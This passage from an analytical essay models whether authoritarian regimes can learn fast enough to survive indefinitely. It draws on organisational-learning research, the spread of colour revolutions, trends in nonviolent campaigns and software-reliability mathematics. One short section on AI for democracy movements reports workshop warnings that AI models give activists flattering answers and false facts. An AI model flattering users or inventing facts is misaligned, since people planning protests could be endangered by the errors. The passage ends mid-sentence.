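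Weyland finds that once the danger had passed, rulers relied less on such shortcuts and learned more systematically, and that counterrevolution advanced gradually, country by country. Research on rocket launches from 1957 to 2017 points the same way. *Take Your Time?* (Desai and Madsen, 2022) found that although organisations generally learn more when they repeat a task quickly, they benefit from a slower pace after a recent failure or when the task is new. The Arab rulers of 2011 had a few weeks to decide what the Tunisian uprising meant for them, whereas the Chinese party's main inquiry into the Soviet collapse took more than a decade. Even so, the party later replaced many of the inquiry's conclusions with more convenient ones.

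### A regime that fires on a crowd

Suppose a regime's troops fire on a crowd in the capital. The protests grow for three days, some units refuse orders, and then the protests stop. Two explanations fit these events equally well. The interior minister says that force saved the regime. A general thinks the shooting nearly brought it down by driving bystanders to join the protests and pushing soldiers close to mutiny, and that the regime survived only because the opposition's leaders quarrelled.

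The table gives each account some invented chances that the regime survives such a crisis.

| | If the minister is right | If the general is right |
|---|---|---|
| The regime fires | 90% | 60% |
| The regime holds back | 60% | 90% |

If the ruler began by thinking the two accounts equally likely, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the probability that the minister is right:

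(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

Surviving the crisis should therefore raise the ruler's confidence in the minister only from 50% to 60%. Raising it above 95% would take eight such crises, with the regime opening fire and surviving each time. If the general is right, the regime has only a 1.7% chance of surviving all eight.

A regime that always fires also learns nothing about the outcomes in the bottom row of the table. Levitt and March describe this as a general problem in which ordinary learning settles an organisation into a routine and ends the experiments that would show whether the routine is any good.

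A worse result next time might not settle the argument either. According to Levitt and March, people who favour a policy tend to blame its failure on the organisation not pursuing it vigorously enough. If the next crowd is larger, the minister can say that the troops should have fired sooner. The minister also has a career to protect, and the general may not want to draw attention to the units that wavered.

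### Forgetting

A sound lesson has to outlast the people who learned it. Organisations store lessons in what Levitt and March call routines, which include rules, procedures, training and shared beliefs. A routine preserves the lesson but not the history behind it, so the people who follow it may not know what it was for. Organisations can also lose routines when many newcomers arrive at once, and they have trouble recalling knowledge they seldom use. After decades of calm, a regime's seldom-used knowledge includes most of what it once knew about surviving a crisis.

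Purges make regimes lose lessons faster. In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai warns that managers may respond to a failure by firing people, or even replacing the whole workforce, instead of treating it as a chance to learn. Autocrats have an extra reason to dismiss officials who helped manage a crisis, because those officials know where the regime is weak. When Lukashenka dismissed his security chief in 2004 for meeting protesters, he may have removed a disloyal official, but he also lost someone who had talked to the protesters.

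Generational change has the same effect more slowly. A Chinese official who was 30 in 1989 turned 67 in 2026, so soon few people in senior posts will have worked in government during the crisis. Official secrecy makes it harder for those who did to pass on what they know. The party censors public discussion of the 1989 crackdown, and Koss found that the local histories officials study have become more flattering.

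Even lessons on the public record can fail to reach the people who need them. The Space Review's *All things old are new again* points out that some causes of the early failures of SpaceX's Falcon 1 rocket resembled those behind failures of rockets first flown decades before.

If a regime forgets at a steady rate, there is a limit to how much it can ever know. Suppose that a crisis comes every ten years, that each teaches one lesson of equal value, and that knowledge fades at the rate Madsen and Desai estimated for failures. About 31% of a lesson is then left when the next crisis arrives, and the stock of knowledge just after each crisis approaches

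1 + 0.31 + 0.31² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 1.45 lessons

A regime that had survived thirty crises would know hardly more than one that had survived three. If its safety depended on this knowledge, its risk of collapse would stop falling at some level above zero, and it would eventually collapse. Nobody has measured how fast regimes forget, so the true limit could be much higher.

Regimes have institutions meant to prevent such losses. Party schools train new officials, archives keep records, and security services pass their methods from officer to officer. Levitt and March accept that passing on a tradition is often straightforward, as in the police, where most recruits come to share the usual conduct and beliefs even if these differ from what made them join. If a regime's institutions could preserve every lesson permanently, forgetting would not limit what it knows.

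But they preserve false lessons as well as true ones. Levitt and March describe a "competency trap", in which an organisation becomes so practised at an inferior method that it never gains enough experience with a better one to make switching worthwhile. They also note that groups within an organisation often preserve a rival account of its past, which becomes more influential if those groups gain power. A regime that enforces a single account may lose these alternatives. The Chinese party, for example, may need people who remember its earlier warning against concentrated power.

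### Which lessons are likely to be sound

Rulers' lessons are most likely to be sound when they concern something specific that happens often and has quick results. Police who deal with hundreds of small protests a year can learn which kinds tend to fade without intervention. When the Syrian government restricted imports in 2011, business owners objected so quickly that officials could hardly mistake the cause. Even then, rulers may judge too soon. *Incremental Organizational Learning from Multilevel Information Sources* found that organisations adjusting a new practice while carrying it out did not wait long enough before assessing earlier changes.

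Lessons about how whole regimes fall have none of these advantages. A ruler may want to know whether reform prevents or starts a collapse, or whether a dominant leader protects or endangers a party. Each case takes decades and has many causes, and a regime cannot try both options in the same circumstances. After 35 years of study, the Soviet collapse still supports opposite answers to both questions.

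A regime is therefore likely to become better at handling small, frequent threats than at avoiding the rare crises that could end it.

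## Opponents learn too

A regime can draw a sound lesson, remember it and still lose the benefit because its opponents learn too. Serbia's opposition failed several times before it overthrew Slobodan Milošević in 2000. By then it had adopted the methods of Gene Sharp, an American theorist of nonviolent resistance. The later colour revolutions copied its campaign.

### How a method of revolution spreads

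The method spread through personal contacts as well as news reports. Beissinger's *Structure and Example in Modular Political Phenomena* describes how Georgian activists visited Belgrade in spring 2003 and met Otpor, the student movement at the centre of the Serbian protests. Within days of returning home, they founded Kmara, which started with 20 members and borrowed Otpor's clenched-fist logo. It grew to 3,000 members, and Georgia's president lost power that November. A centre run by Otpor veterans then trained 14 leaders of Pora, the main Ukrainian youth movement. Young Kyrgyz who had gone to Ukraine as election observers came back and started their own movement.

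Each success made further attempts more likely, because it supplied a plan and showed that what people had thought impossible could be done. The winners also had reason to spread the method, since a new government is safer when its neighbours resemble it. Foreign money helped too. The United States spent 65 million dollars promoting democracy in Ukraine in the years before the Orange Revolution of 2004. Afterwards, youth movements modelled on Otpor multiplied across the region, including in countries where they had poor prospects.

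Some imitators did not understand why the method worked. It depended on a stolen election, which angered people and gave them a date to gather. Activists in Armenia in 2004 and Belarus in 2005 tried to start revolutions without a stolen election. Each attempt drew two or three thousand people, and the authorities soon broke it up.

### Why later imitators mostly fail

For a while, the example of a successful revolution can make up for unfavourable conditions elsewhere, so a few revolutions succeed where they would otherwise have failed. But later attempts tend to face stronger regimes, whose rulers have already seen the method used.

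Beissinger describes two ways officials respond. In "elite defection" they decide they are losing and change sides, as many Soviet officials did when nationalist movements spread in the late 1980s. In "elite learning" they still believe in their institutions, conclude that the fallen rulers made foolish mistakes, and create new obstacles for the opposition. A foreign collapse can therefore weaken a regime or strengthen it, depending on whether its officials think it has a future.

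In 2007, Beissinger listed ten conditions that help this kind of revolution, including widespread electoral fraud, a sizeable opposition in parliament and weak ties between the rulers and the police. Georgia and Ukraine had all ten, Serbia nine and Kyrgyzstan seven. Nine other post-communist countries with a record of flawed elections were due to vote between 2007 and 2010. Of these, Armenia had seven, Moldova six and the rest five or fewer.

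Later events fit the list well. Moldova's Communists lost power in 2009, after facing protests over one election and losing the repeat election. Armenia's government crushed a protest movement in 2008, but a peaceful uprising removed the ruling party ten years later. The regimes in the other seven countries were still in power in 2025.

This makes it harder to credit the rulers' learning, because the revolutions failed mostly where they would probably have failed anyway. But learning may have shaped some of the ten conditions, including the presence of foreign groups that promote democracy. Several governments expelled such groups because of the earlier revolutions. By 2007 the Soros Foundation, which had paid for the Georgians' trip to Belgrade, could no longer work in Belarus, Russia, Turkmenistan or Uzbekistan.

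Kyrgyzstan shows how much can still depend on a ruler's choices. Its opposition never gathered more than about 15,000 people, fewer than the 20,000 who protested unsuccessfully in Azerbaijan in 2005 and in Belarus in 2006. President Askar Akaev at first rejected his aides' advice to order violence. When thugs linked to the government beat demonstrators, an angry crowd stormed the presidential palace. Many post-Soviet leaders concluded that Akaev had been too soft. Two months later, forces under Uzbekistan's president, Islam Karimov, killed up to 500 people at a demonstration in Andijan.

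### Moves and countermoves

Opponents learn something about what to avoid from every countermeasure. If police arrest a movement's leaders, the next movement can try to do without leaders. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) describes how young activists now prefer loose digital networks to hierarchies, which makes their movements quicker to mobilise and harder to suppress. But it also means that nobody can restrain violent members or make a promise on the movement's behalf in negotiations.

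The longest such contest is over the loyalty of the police and army. In Belgrade in 2000, police officers pretended not to hear an order to fire on the crowd, and activists listening on stolen walkie-talkies realised they had won. According to Chenoweth (2025), in *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, governments now warn recruits that protesters will offer them flowers and that foreign enemies are behind it. They also pay insiders in advance, purge anyone whose loyalty they doubt, and leave some of the violence to men in plain clothes.

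Movements can respond by focusing on groups other than the police. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports Chenoweth's advice to concentrate on business owners and others whose support for the regime is less firm. Chenoweth and two colleagues found that this can set off a cascade of defections even when few people take part. If movements follow the advice, better-trained police will protect a regime less than they do now.

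A countermeasure can also start the crisis it was meant to prevent. In September 2025, Nepal's government banned 26 social media platforms amid public anger over the luxuries of politicians' children. The government fell within a week, and activists used Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, to choose an interim prime minister.

Opponents also learn false lessons. Chenoweth's research found that governments almost always gave way once a campaign's peak turnout reached 3.5% of the population, and Harvard Magazine quotes an organiser who calls this "kind of a golden rule". But movements in Bahrain and Brunei passed that threshold and failed, and Chenoweth describes the figure only as a rule of thumb. Organisers who aim for a headcount may neglect strikes and boycotts, which often do more damage.

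### What decides who pulls ahead

Suppose a regime starts with a hazard of 2% a year. Its own learning lowers the hazard continuously at a rate r, and its opponents' learning raises it at a rate o. After t years the hazard is

h(t) = 0.02 × e^(−(r − o)t)

If r is greater than o, the total hazard over all time is 0.02 / (r − o). If the two are equal, the hazard stays at 2%, and if o is greater, it rises. The table uses an r of 0.02, which would halve the hazard every 35 years if opponents learned nothing.

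| Share of the regime's gain that opponents cancel | Hazard | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|
| None | Halves every 35 years | 37% |
| Half | Halves every 69 years | 13.5% |
| Nine-tenths | Halves every 347 years | 1 in 22,000 |
| All | Stays at 2% | 0 |
| More than all | Rises | 0 |

If opponents learn as fast as the regime does, both sides become more skilled every year but the risk of collapse stays the same, so the regime cannot last forever. Even a regime that always keeps a narrow lead over its opponents has almost no chance of doing so.

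Which side gains the advantage depends partly on practice. Police learn from every demonstration, while a group of activists may attempt a revolution only once. Regular elections narrow this gap because an opposition that fails can prepare for the next vote. Beissinger counts 29 seriously flawed elections in 14 post-communist countries between 2000 and 2006, and 12 of those countries had more than one. Activists can also study campaigns abroad, but rulers can do the same.

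The experience each side loses matters as much as what it gains. A defeated movement may lose its best organisers to death, prison or exile, and Chenoweth and Cebul note that youthful campaigns tend to meet harsher repression even though they are no more violent than others. The officials who defeated the movement keep their jobs unless the ruler purges them. Over a single crisis and its aftermath, the regime therefore usually gains more experience than its opponents and loses less.

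Over many crises the opposition also has an advantage, because it can fail repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. Exiles can teach other activists, as Otpor's veterans did, and a new generation may use methods the police have not seen before. A regime is most likely to keep its lead if it can break up opposition organisations faster than they recruit and cut them off from outside help.

Nobody has measured r or o for any country. The overall record of uprisings and collapses shows at most the difference between them.

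### Nonviolent campaigns now win less often

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) counts 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a national leadership or win territorial independence. Of those that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded and 26% of the violent ones did. A campaign counts as a success if it reaches its goal within a year of its peak.

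The success rate of nonviolent campaigns was above 40% in every decade from the 1960s until about 2010, and it reached 65% in the 1990s. Between 2010 and 2019 it was below 34%, while the rate for violent campaigns was 8%. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, date the start of the nonviolent decline to 2001.

The decline seems to have continued. In 2025 Chenoweth said that success rates had fallen especially fast over the previous ten years, and that movements for limited reforms were also losing more often. In a later tally by Chenoweth and Cebul, 46% of 199 nonviolent campaigns between 1990 and 2020 succeeded, but that average doesn't show the drop. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, which Chenoweth directs, estimates that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have been defeated. That is so far from the other figures that the lab must be counting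 a narrower group of movements or using a stricter test of success.

One explanation is that governments have become better at repressing opponents of all kinds. Chenoweth argued for this in 2025 on the grounds that armed and unarmed movements are both failing more often. Harvard Magazine also reported that security forces now defect less often. But armed groups have also done worse because the superpowers stopped financing dozens of them when the Cold War ended.

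In 2020 Chenoweth mostly blamed the movements. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Organisers relied too much on street demonstrations, which social media makes easy to call at short notice, and too little on strikes and patient organising. The share of nonviolent movements with a violent fringe rose from about a third to more than half. Governments are partly responsible for these weaknesses because they often infiltrate movements to provoke violence, which makes the weaknesses hard to separate from smarter repression.

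A third possibility is that people now start campaigns that are less likely to succeed. The number of new nonviolent campaigns rose from 60 in the 2000s to 96 in the 2010s. Suppose 60 well-placed campaigns succeed half the time and inspire another 36 that succeed a tenth of the time. The overall success rate would fall from 50% to 35%, even though no regime had learned anything. Beissinger's account of latecomers would lead us to expect such a decline. Chenoweth considered a similar statistical effect but doubted it, because armed campaigns became both rarer and less successful.

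The threat to regimes depends on both the number of campaigns and the chance that each succeeds. A 45% success rate among the 60 campaigns of the 2000s would mean 27 successes. A one-third success rate among the 96 campaigns of the 2010s would mean 32, though many of those campaigns had not ended by 2019. Rulers may be defeating a larger share of campaigns without being any safer, because they face more of them.

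The underlying research is also disputed. Crabtree and Holbein's *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (2026) reanalyses the 2011 book by Chenoweth and Maria Stephan that made the case for nonviolence. It reports misreported results in the book, and conclusions that changed under modest changes to the statistical model. The criticism concerns the claim that nonviolent campaigns do better than violent ones. The decline in success over time may therefore survive it, but that finding depends on similar judgements about what counts as a campaign and a success.

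### Collapses and coups since 1946

Most autocracies that collapse do not fall to mass campaigns, so collapses have to be counted separately. *The Digital Dictators* (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, 2020), using data in the tradition of Geddes, Wright and Frantz, counts 198 collapses of authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2000, and 44 between 2000 and 2017. There were roughly 70 dictatorships in an average year of the earlier period and 60 in the later one, so the annual rate of collapse fell from about 5% to about 4%.

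The decline in coups accounts for all of this fall. Coups ended about a third of the regimes that collapsed before 2000, but only about 9% of those that collapsed afterwards. The rate of collapse from all other causes was about 3.5% a year in both periods. It isn't clear that the decline in coups has lasted. Between 2020 and 2023 soldiers seized power in Mali, Myanmar, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon. Some of the governments they removed were elected, but one family had held Gabon's presidency since 1967.

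*Patterns of Regime Breakdown Since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2020) examines nearly 2,000 regimes, democratic and otherwise, since 1789. It finds that breakdowns have come in cycles instead of becoming steadily rarer or more common. If regimes had been accumulating lessons for two centuries, one would expect at least some decline in breakdowns.

V-Dem also found that autocracies outnumbered democracies by 91 to 88 at the end of 2024, for the first time in over twenty years. But the total includes countries that recently stopped being democracies, so it is not evidence that older regimes have become more secure.

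A clear fall in the collapse rate could have causes other than learning by rulers. The upheavals around 1990 removed many of the weakest regimes, and economic growth, support from China or Russia, or a shortage of officers seeking power could also lower the rate. If rulers and their opponents both learned, the effects could cancel out and leave the rate flat.

### Regimes and governments that fell between 2024 and 2026

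Mass protest can still succeed, although it does so less often than before. European Democracy Hub's *The 2025 Surge in Global Protests Is Continuing in 2026* (2026) describes a wave of youth-led protest that began to build in 2024. Some of the movements removed authoritarian regimes, while others removed only a government or a president. The table lists prominent upheavals, including three in which the regime survived.

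| Country | Autocracy beforehand? | What fell | Had the rulers prepared for the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, August 2024 | Yes | The regime | For rival parties, but not for a student revolt |
| Syria, December 2024 | Yes | The regime | Not for the loss of its allies' help |
| Nepal, September 2025 | No | The government | No |
| Peru, October 2025 | No | The president | No, her allies in Congress deserted her |
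| Madagascar, October 2025 | Borderline | The president and most institutions | Not well enough for a mutiny |
| Tanzania, October 2025 | Yes | Nothing | Yes, for protest |
| Venezuela, January 2026 | Yes | The leader | For protests and coups, but not for his capture by American forces |
| Iran, early 2026 | Yes | The leader | Yes, for protest, and partly for losing its leader |

Bangladesh is the clearest case of an experienced autocrat losing power. In 2018 the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, calmed student protests over quotas for government jobs by abolishing the quotas. A court restored them in June 2024, and the students came back. This time she did not make an adequate concession in time, and her forces killed hundreds. The killings brought out far larger crowds, the army would not hold them back, and she fled to India. CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups, describes the election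 of February 2026 as the country's first credible national vote in almost two decades.

In Madagascar, protests over water and power cuts ended when an army unit called CAPSAT turned on President Andry Rajoelina. The same unit had helped bring him to power in 2009, so he had good reason to know the danger. But Chenoweth and Cebul point out that the coup left protesters facing a military government. This supports Mark Beissinger's observation in Democracy Paradox's *Mark Beissinger on Contemporary Urban Civic Revolutions* (2022) that revolutions have become more frequent and less violent but bring less change.

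Tanzania's security forces killed more than a thousand people after the election of October 2025, and the party that has ruled since independence stayed in power. In Venezuela, the vice-president took over after Nicolás Maduro was captured. In *How Maduro's Dictatorship Plans to Survive*, the opposition politician Freddy Guevara warns that Maduro's successors care more about preserving the regime than about democratic reform.

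Iran's regime survived the hardest test of all. It lost a possible successor to the supreme leader in a helicopter crash in May 2024, and Israel then crippled its regional allies (Sohrabi 2026, *Two years after Raisi’s crash*). Protests began in late December 2025, when the rial had fallen to a record low of 1.43 million to the dollar (Ben Taleblu 2026, *Why These Iranian Protests Are Different*). The authorities killed thousands of people. In late February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

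His son Mojtaba succeeded him and, as of October, had not appeared in public. *How is the Iranian regime still standing?* (Ali, 2026) attributes the regime's survival to security forces that stayed united and a divided opposition. The outlet is hostile to Tehran and had no reason to exaggerate the regime's strength. On 5 December, *Iran’s Regime Trapped in Its Own “Neither War Nor Peace” Strategy* (Hakam, 2026) still described a government under severe pressure but in power. The Revolutionary Guards, the military force that protects the system, have gained influence over clerics and civilians. If the Guards come to decide who rules, the old regime could end without an uprising.

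Iran's security forces had faced nationwide protests in 2009, 2019 and 2022, and that practice may partly explain why the regime survived. Where regimes fell, the rulers had usually faced a similar threat before, but this time the army, the allies or the crowd behaved differently. At most three of the regimes in the table collapsed. With about 90 autocracies over three years, that is roughly 1% a year. The table is not a full count, but it suggests that the overall rate of collapse can be low even when the news is dramatic.

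### Digital tools and AI in opponents' hands

In Russia in 2018, a group built an algorithm that searched video from polling stations for unusual movements around the ballot boxes. According to Chenoweth, it identified hundreds of cases of ballot stuffing. No team of volunteers could have watched so much footage. But as in Belarus in 2004, proof of fraud threatens a regime only if it reaches the public.

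*AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) reports on a workshop of activists, scholars and technologists. Belarusian activists had put forward a chatbot as a fictional election candidate to protest the limits on real ones. In Venezuela, AI-generated newscasters reported on the 2024 crackdown, sparing human presenters the risk of showing their faces. Less visible uses include translating documents, sorting door-to-door canvassing results and answering supporters' messages. Some organisers were surprised that people responded well to a chatbot even when they knew it was one.

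Movements could also use AI to rehearse, by giving a model their plans and asking how the government might respond. This is safer than finding out during a protest, but a wrong answer about how the police will behave could get people killed. Participants at the workshop warned that models produce flattering answers and false facts, and often lack local information. They also warned that governments may be using AI to rehearse too.

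So far governments probably gain more from the technology. They have money, data and control of the network, while activists who organise online leave records for the police to find. Chenoweth describes how Myanmar's military shut off the internet to stop people organising, then restored it after atrocities so that the news would frighten them. The workshop participants also thought movements had less technical knowledge than their authoritarian opponents. Nobody yet knows how much the tools help. The group planned its first rigorous evaluation for the autumn and winter of 2026.

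AI might help movements most after a defeat, when their experienced organisers are in prison or abroad. A model trained on the history of nonviolent resistance could teach newcomers some of what those people knew, and arrests would not remove it. But Chenoweth and colleagues also report a worry that activists become skilled organisers by doing routine work. If software takes over that work, movements may develop fewer experienced people to lead the next attempt.

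## Whether the risk falls fast enough

If a regime draws sound lessons, remembers them and stays ahead of its opponents, its hazard falls. But it has a chance of lasting forever only if the hazard keeps falling fast enough for centuries, and no historical record is long enough to show that. Simple models can show which kinds of learning would be enough. The four models below are illustrations with mostly invented numbers, and they leave out nearly everything about politics except where lessons come from and what they change.

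A hazard figure combines how often serious crises happen with the fatality ratio, which is the share of those crises that end the regime. A regime with a 2% hazard might face a crisis every four or five years and survive ten out of eleven, or face one every fifty years and be certain to fall. Learning could reduce either the frequency of crises or the fatality ratio, with very different results.

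### Learning only from its own near-misses

The regime that faces a crisis every four or five years has a crisis rate of 22% a year, with a 2% hazard of collapse and a 20% rate of near-misses. This example assumes that the regime learns enough from each near-miss to halve the rate of all later crises, that it never forgets, that conditions never change, that it learns nothing from abroad, and that the fatality ratio stays at 1 in 11. The first three assumptions are generous, given the evidence on how organisations learn and forget.

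The first crisis comes after about 4.5 years on average (1/0.22), the next after another 9, the next after another 18, and so on. The first n crises therefore take about 4.5 × (2ⁿ − 1) years, and the regime survives all of them with probability (10/11)ⁿ. Its chance of surviving t years is then roughly

S(t) ≈ (10/11)ⁿ, where n = log₂(1 + 0.22t)

Over a thousand years, the regime faces about 7.8 crises and has a 48% chance of surviving them all. Over a million years, it faces about 17.7 and has an 18% chance. If it did not learn, its hazard would stay at 2%, and its chance of lasting even a thousand years would be 2 in a billion. The table also includes a regime that learns less from each near-miss and one that learns more.

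| Each near-miss cuts the crisis rate by | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 1 million years | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 5% | 1 in 9,000 | 0 |
| Half | 48% | 18% | 0 |
| Nine-tenths | 73% | 55% | 0 |

(These figures use average waiting times. Letting the waits vary at random would raise them by a percentage point or two at most.)

The last column is zero however much the regime learns. Each near-miss lowers the crisis rate, but the rate then stays constant and above zero until the next crisis, so another crisis always comes. No regime can survive an endless series of crises if each has a 1 in 11 chance of ending it. This kind of learning makes the hazard shrink roughly in proportion to 1/t, the borderline case in which the sum of the yearly hazards still grows without limit.

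Software engineers have used the same form of model for half a century. *A Study on Markov Process Modeling for Software Reliability Assessment* (Li, 2023) describes one that Moranda proposed in 1975, in which every failure of a program multiplies its failure rate by a fixed factor. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) includes a closely related model, in which the expected number of failures by time t is α ln(βt + 1), where α and β are constants that engineers fit to the data. Like the number of crises in the regime model, this number grows very slowly but never levels off.

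Now suppose that near-misses teach the regime how to survive crises but not how to avoid them. Crises keep coming at 22% a year for ever, but each one halves the fatality ratio. The chance of surviving all of them is

(1 − 1/11) × (1 − 1/22) × (1 − 1/44) × … ≈ 0.83

This regime has an 83% chance of lasting forever, even though crises never become less frequent. If they came once every five thousand years instead of once every five, the regime would take longer to get through the dangerous early ones, but its chance of surviving them all would be the same, because the calculation doesn't include how often crises occur.

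The fatality ratio does have to fall quickly. If it goes from 1/11 to 1/12, then to 1/13 and so on, the chance of surviving n crises is

10/11 × 11/12 × 12/13 × … = 10/(10 + n)

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The regime has a 50% chance of surviving ten crises and a 10% chance of surviving ninety, and the chance continues towards zero. So a regime that learns only from its own crises needs a fatality ratio that falls, and falls fast, to have any chance of permanence.

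### Learning from other regimes

A regime that also learns from foreign collapses can become safer during its own quiet years. Between 2000 and 2017, 44 authoritarian regimes collapsed, or about 2.5 a year. Assume that this supply continues for ever, whatever happens at home, and that each collapse teaches every surviving regime a lesson that cuts its crisis rate by 1%. The fatality ratio stays at 1 in 11. A hazard that starts at 2% then falls by about 2.5% of its current level each year:

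h(t) = 0.02 × e^(−0.025t)

The cumulative hazard approaches 0.02/0.025 = 0.8, so the regime has about a 45% chance of lasting forever.

It has that chance even though its crises never become less deadly, because the crises can stop for good. If the crisis rate starts at 22% a year and falls by 2.5% a year, the regime should expect only about 8.8 crises in total (0.22/0.025), and it may survive them all. By contrast, a regime that learns only from its own near-misses stops becoming safer as soon as the crises stop, so another one eventually comes.

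The result is sensitive to how much the regime learns from each foreign collapse. If each one cuts the hazard by 0.1% instead of 1%, the cumulative hazard approaches 8 and the chance that the regime never collapses is about 1 in 3,000. The same happens if each lesson cuts the hazard by 1% but the regime learns from only one collapse in ten. Such selective learning is plausible, since Arab rulers in 2011 learned mainly from nearby countries with similar political systems.

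To keep learning at a steady rate, a regime also needs other regimes to keep collapsing. But if learning makes one regime safer, it should make the others safer too, leaving fewer collapses to study.

Suppose ten regimes pool their lessons. Each starts with the 22% crisis rate and the fatality ratio of 1 in 11, and every crisis in any of them halves the crisis rate in all ten. When a regime falls, a new one that knows all the lessons takes its place, so the pool stays the same size. The group has 2.2 crises a year at first, and the first lesson comes within about six months. Any particular regime has a 1 in 10 chance of being the one in crisis and a 1 in 11 chance of falling if it is, so

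S(t) ≈ (1 − 1/110)ⁿ, where n = log₂(1 + 2.2t)

| | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| One regime alone, each crisis halves the rate | 48% | 18% |
| One of ten that share lessons, each crisis halves the rate | 90% | 82% |
| One regime alone, each crisis cuts the rate by a tenth | 5% | 1 in 9,000 |
| One of ten that share lessons, each crisis cuts the rate by a tenth | 62% | 34% |

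Sharing lessons helps a great deal because the regime then learns mostly from crises that endanger other regimes. Its chance of lasting forever is still zero, since all the lessons come from crises and these become rare everywhere at once. But with the stronger kind of learning, its chance of survival would stay above one half for about 3 × 10²² years, until long after the Sun has burned out, so the mathematical certainty of collapse has no practical importance here. Doubts about the assumptions matter far more. One foreign crisis is unlikely to halve the risk for nine other governments, and opponents can also share lessons across borders.

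A single regime that ruled the world would have no foreign collapses to learn from. It could still study the regimes that fell before it took over, but their number would be fixed, and the oldest would resemble its own situation less and less. After learning what it could from them, it would depend on its own near-misses. Forethought's scenario avoids this problem mainly because its world government faces very few threats to begin with.

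### A fixed list of weaknesses

In the models so far, each lesson reduces every danger, but many real lessons fix narrower problems. After protesters camped in central Minsk in 2006, for instance, the Belarusian police learned to stop crowds from gathering there. Suppose a regime starts with N hidden weaknesses, each a specific way it can fall. A weakness remains until it causes a crisis. If the regime survives the crisis, it repairs that weakness permanently.

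Computer programs contain similar hidden faults. In a 1972 model by Jelinski and Moranda, which Li also describes, the failure rate drops by an equal step each time engineers remove a fault and reaches zero after the last one. The model is hard to apply to a real program because nobody knows how often each hidden fault will cause a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, found a limit on the failure rate that holds whatever those frequencies are.

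Their argument carries over to a regime directly. A weakness that shows itself at an average rate of λ per year is still hidden after t years with probability e^(−λt). Only a hidden weakness can cause a crisis, so its expected contribution to the crisis rate at time t is

λe^(−λt)

If λ is high, the weakness has almost certainly come to light already. If λ is low, the weakness is probably still there but hardly ever does anything. The most troublesome weakness lies somewhere between, where the derivative with respect to λ is zero:

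e^(−λt) × (1 − λt) = 0

This gives λ = 1/t. After fifty years, for example, the worst kind of weakness to have is one that shows itself about once in fifty years. Putting λ = 1/t back into the expression gives a contribution of 1/(et), and no weakness can contribute more than that at time t. For N weaknesses together,

crisis rate at time t ≤ N/(et)

A regime that began with 20 weaknesses would have a crisis rate of at most 15% after 50 years and 1.5% after 500. If 1 in 11 crises were fatal, its hazard would be at most 1.3% after 50 years and 0.13% after 500.

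The limit N/(et) shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so adding it up over all time gives an infinite total, which seems to rule out permanence. But no weakness can be the worst kind at every date. One that shows itself about once in fifty years reaches the limit in year 50, yet the chance that it is still hidden in year 500 is less than 1 in 20,000. Each weakness causes one crisis at most, so N weaknesses cause at most N crises however long the regime lasts. If each crisis is fatal with probability p, the chance of never collapsing is at least

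(1 − p)^N

It is "at least" because the regime might repair some weaknesses before they cause a crisis, perhaps by studying other countries.

| Weaknesses at the start | 1 crisis in 100 is fatal | 1 in 11 is fatal | 1 in 2 is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 62% | 3% |
| 20 | 82% | 15% | 1 in a million |
| 100 | 37% | 1 in 14,000 | Practically 0 |

A finite list therefore always leaves some chance of permanence, but the chance may be tiny.

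*Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) extends the argument to the chance of surviving a further period. For a single fault, this chance never falls to zero, because the fault may already be gone. For a regime that began with 20 weaknesses and a fatality ratio of 1 in 11, the paper's method gives at least a 62% chance of lasting as long again as it already has. The paper compares its results with a rule by the software researchers Littlewood and Strigini for someone who knows nothing about the faults and considers every failure rate equally likely. Under this rule, a system that has run for T years without failing has a T/(T + t) chance of running for another t years. A regime would therefore have an even chance of lasting as long again and no chance of lasting forever.

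So the hope of permanence depends on assuming that a regime's list of weaknesses is finite, and a long record of survival cannot confirm that. Engineers can estimate the number of faults in a program from its length, but Bishop and Bloomfield warn that it is hard to be sure the estimate is close, and that their limit fails once more than the estimated N faults turn up. Nobody has a comparable way to count a regime's weaknesses.

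The limit has held up fairly well for software. In one experiment with 31 known faults, most of the intervals between failures were at least as long as the theory predicted. For one type of telephone exchange, reliability was sometimes more than ten times better than the worst case, but it fell back after long use, apparently because engineers were installing new exchanges that people used differently. Bishop and Bloomfield expect the theory to work best for simple, mass-produced software whose faults are easy to diagnose and correct, which is very unlike a government.

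### What the assumptions mean in politics

The theory assumes that removing one fault does not affect the others, but in politics a repair often does harm elsewhere. The Syrian government outlasted an uprising by methods that ruined the economy it needed to pay its soldiers. Counterbalancing the regular army with rival forces has similar side effects. Erica De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) finds that creating a new security force raises the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. *6+1 Questions* (2021), a short Duck of Minerva interview about De Bruin's later book, attributes this to the resentment that counterbalancing breeds within the army. Counterbalancing also makes a coup attempt more likely to grow into a civil war.

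Bishop and Bloomfield reply that faulty repairs make little difference after enough time, because a new fault that replaces an old one is subject to the same limit, counted from the date of the bad repair. In the experiment with 31 faults, a bad correction made one failure come far too early, but reliability soon recovered.

That reply works for an occasional bad repair but not for a regime that makes them regularly. Suppose each weakness is fatal with probability 1/11 when it shows itself, and that a surviving regime's repair creates one new weakness with probability q. The chance s that neither a given weakness nor any that descend from it ever brings the regime down satisfies

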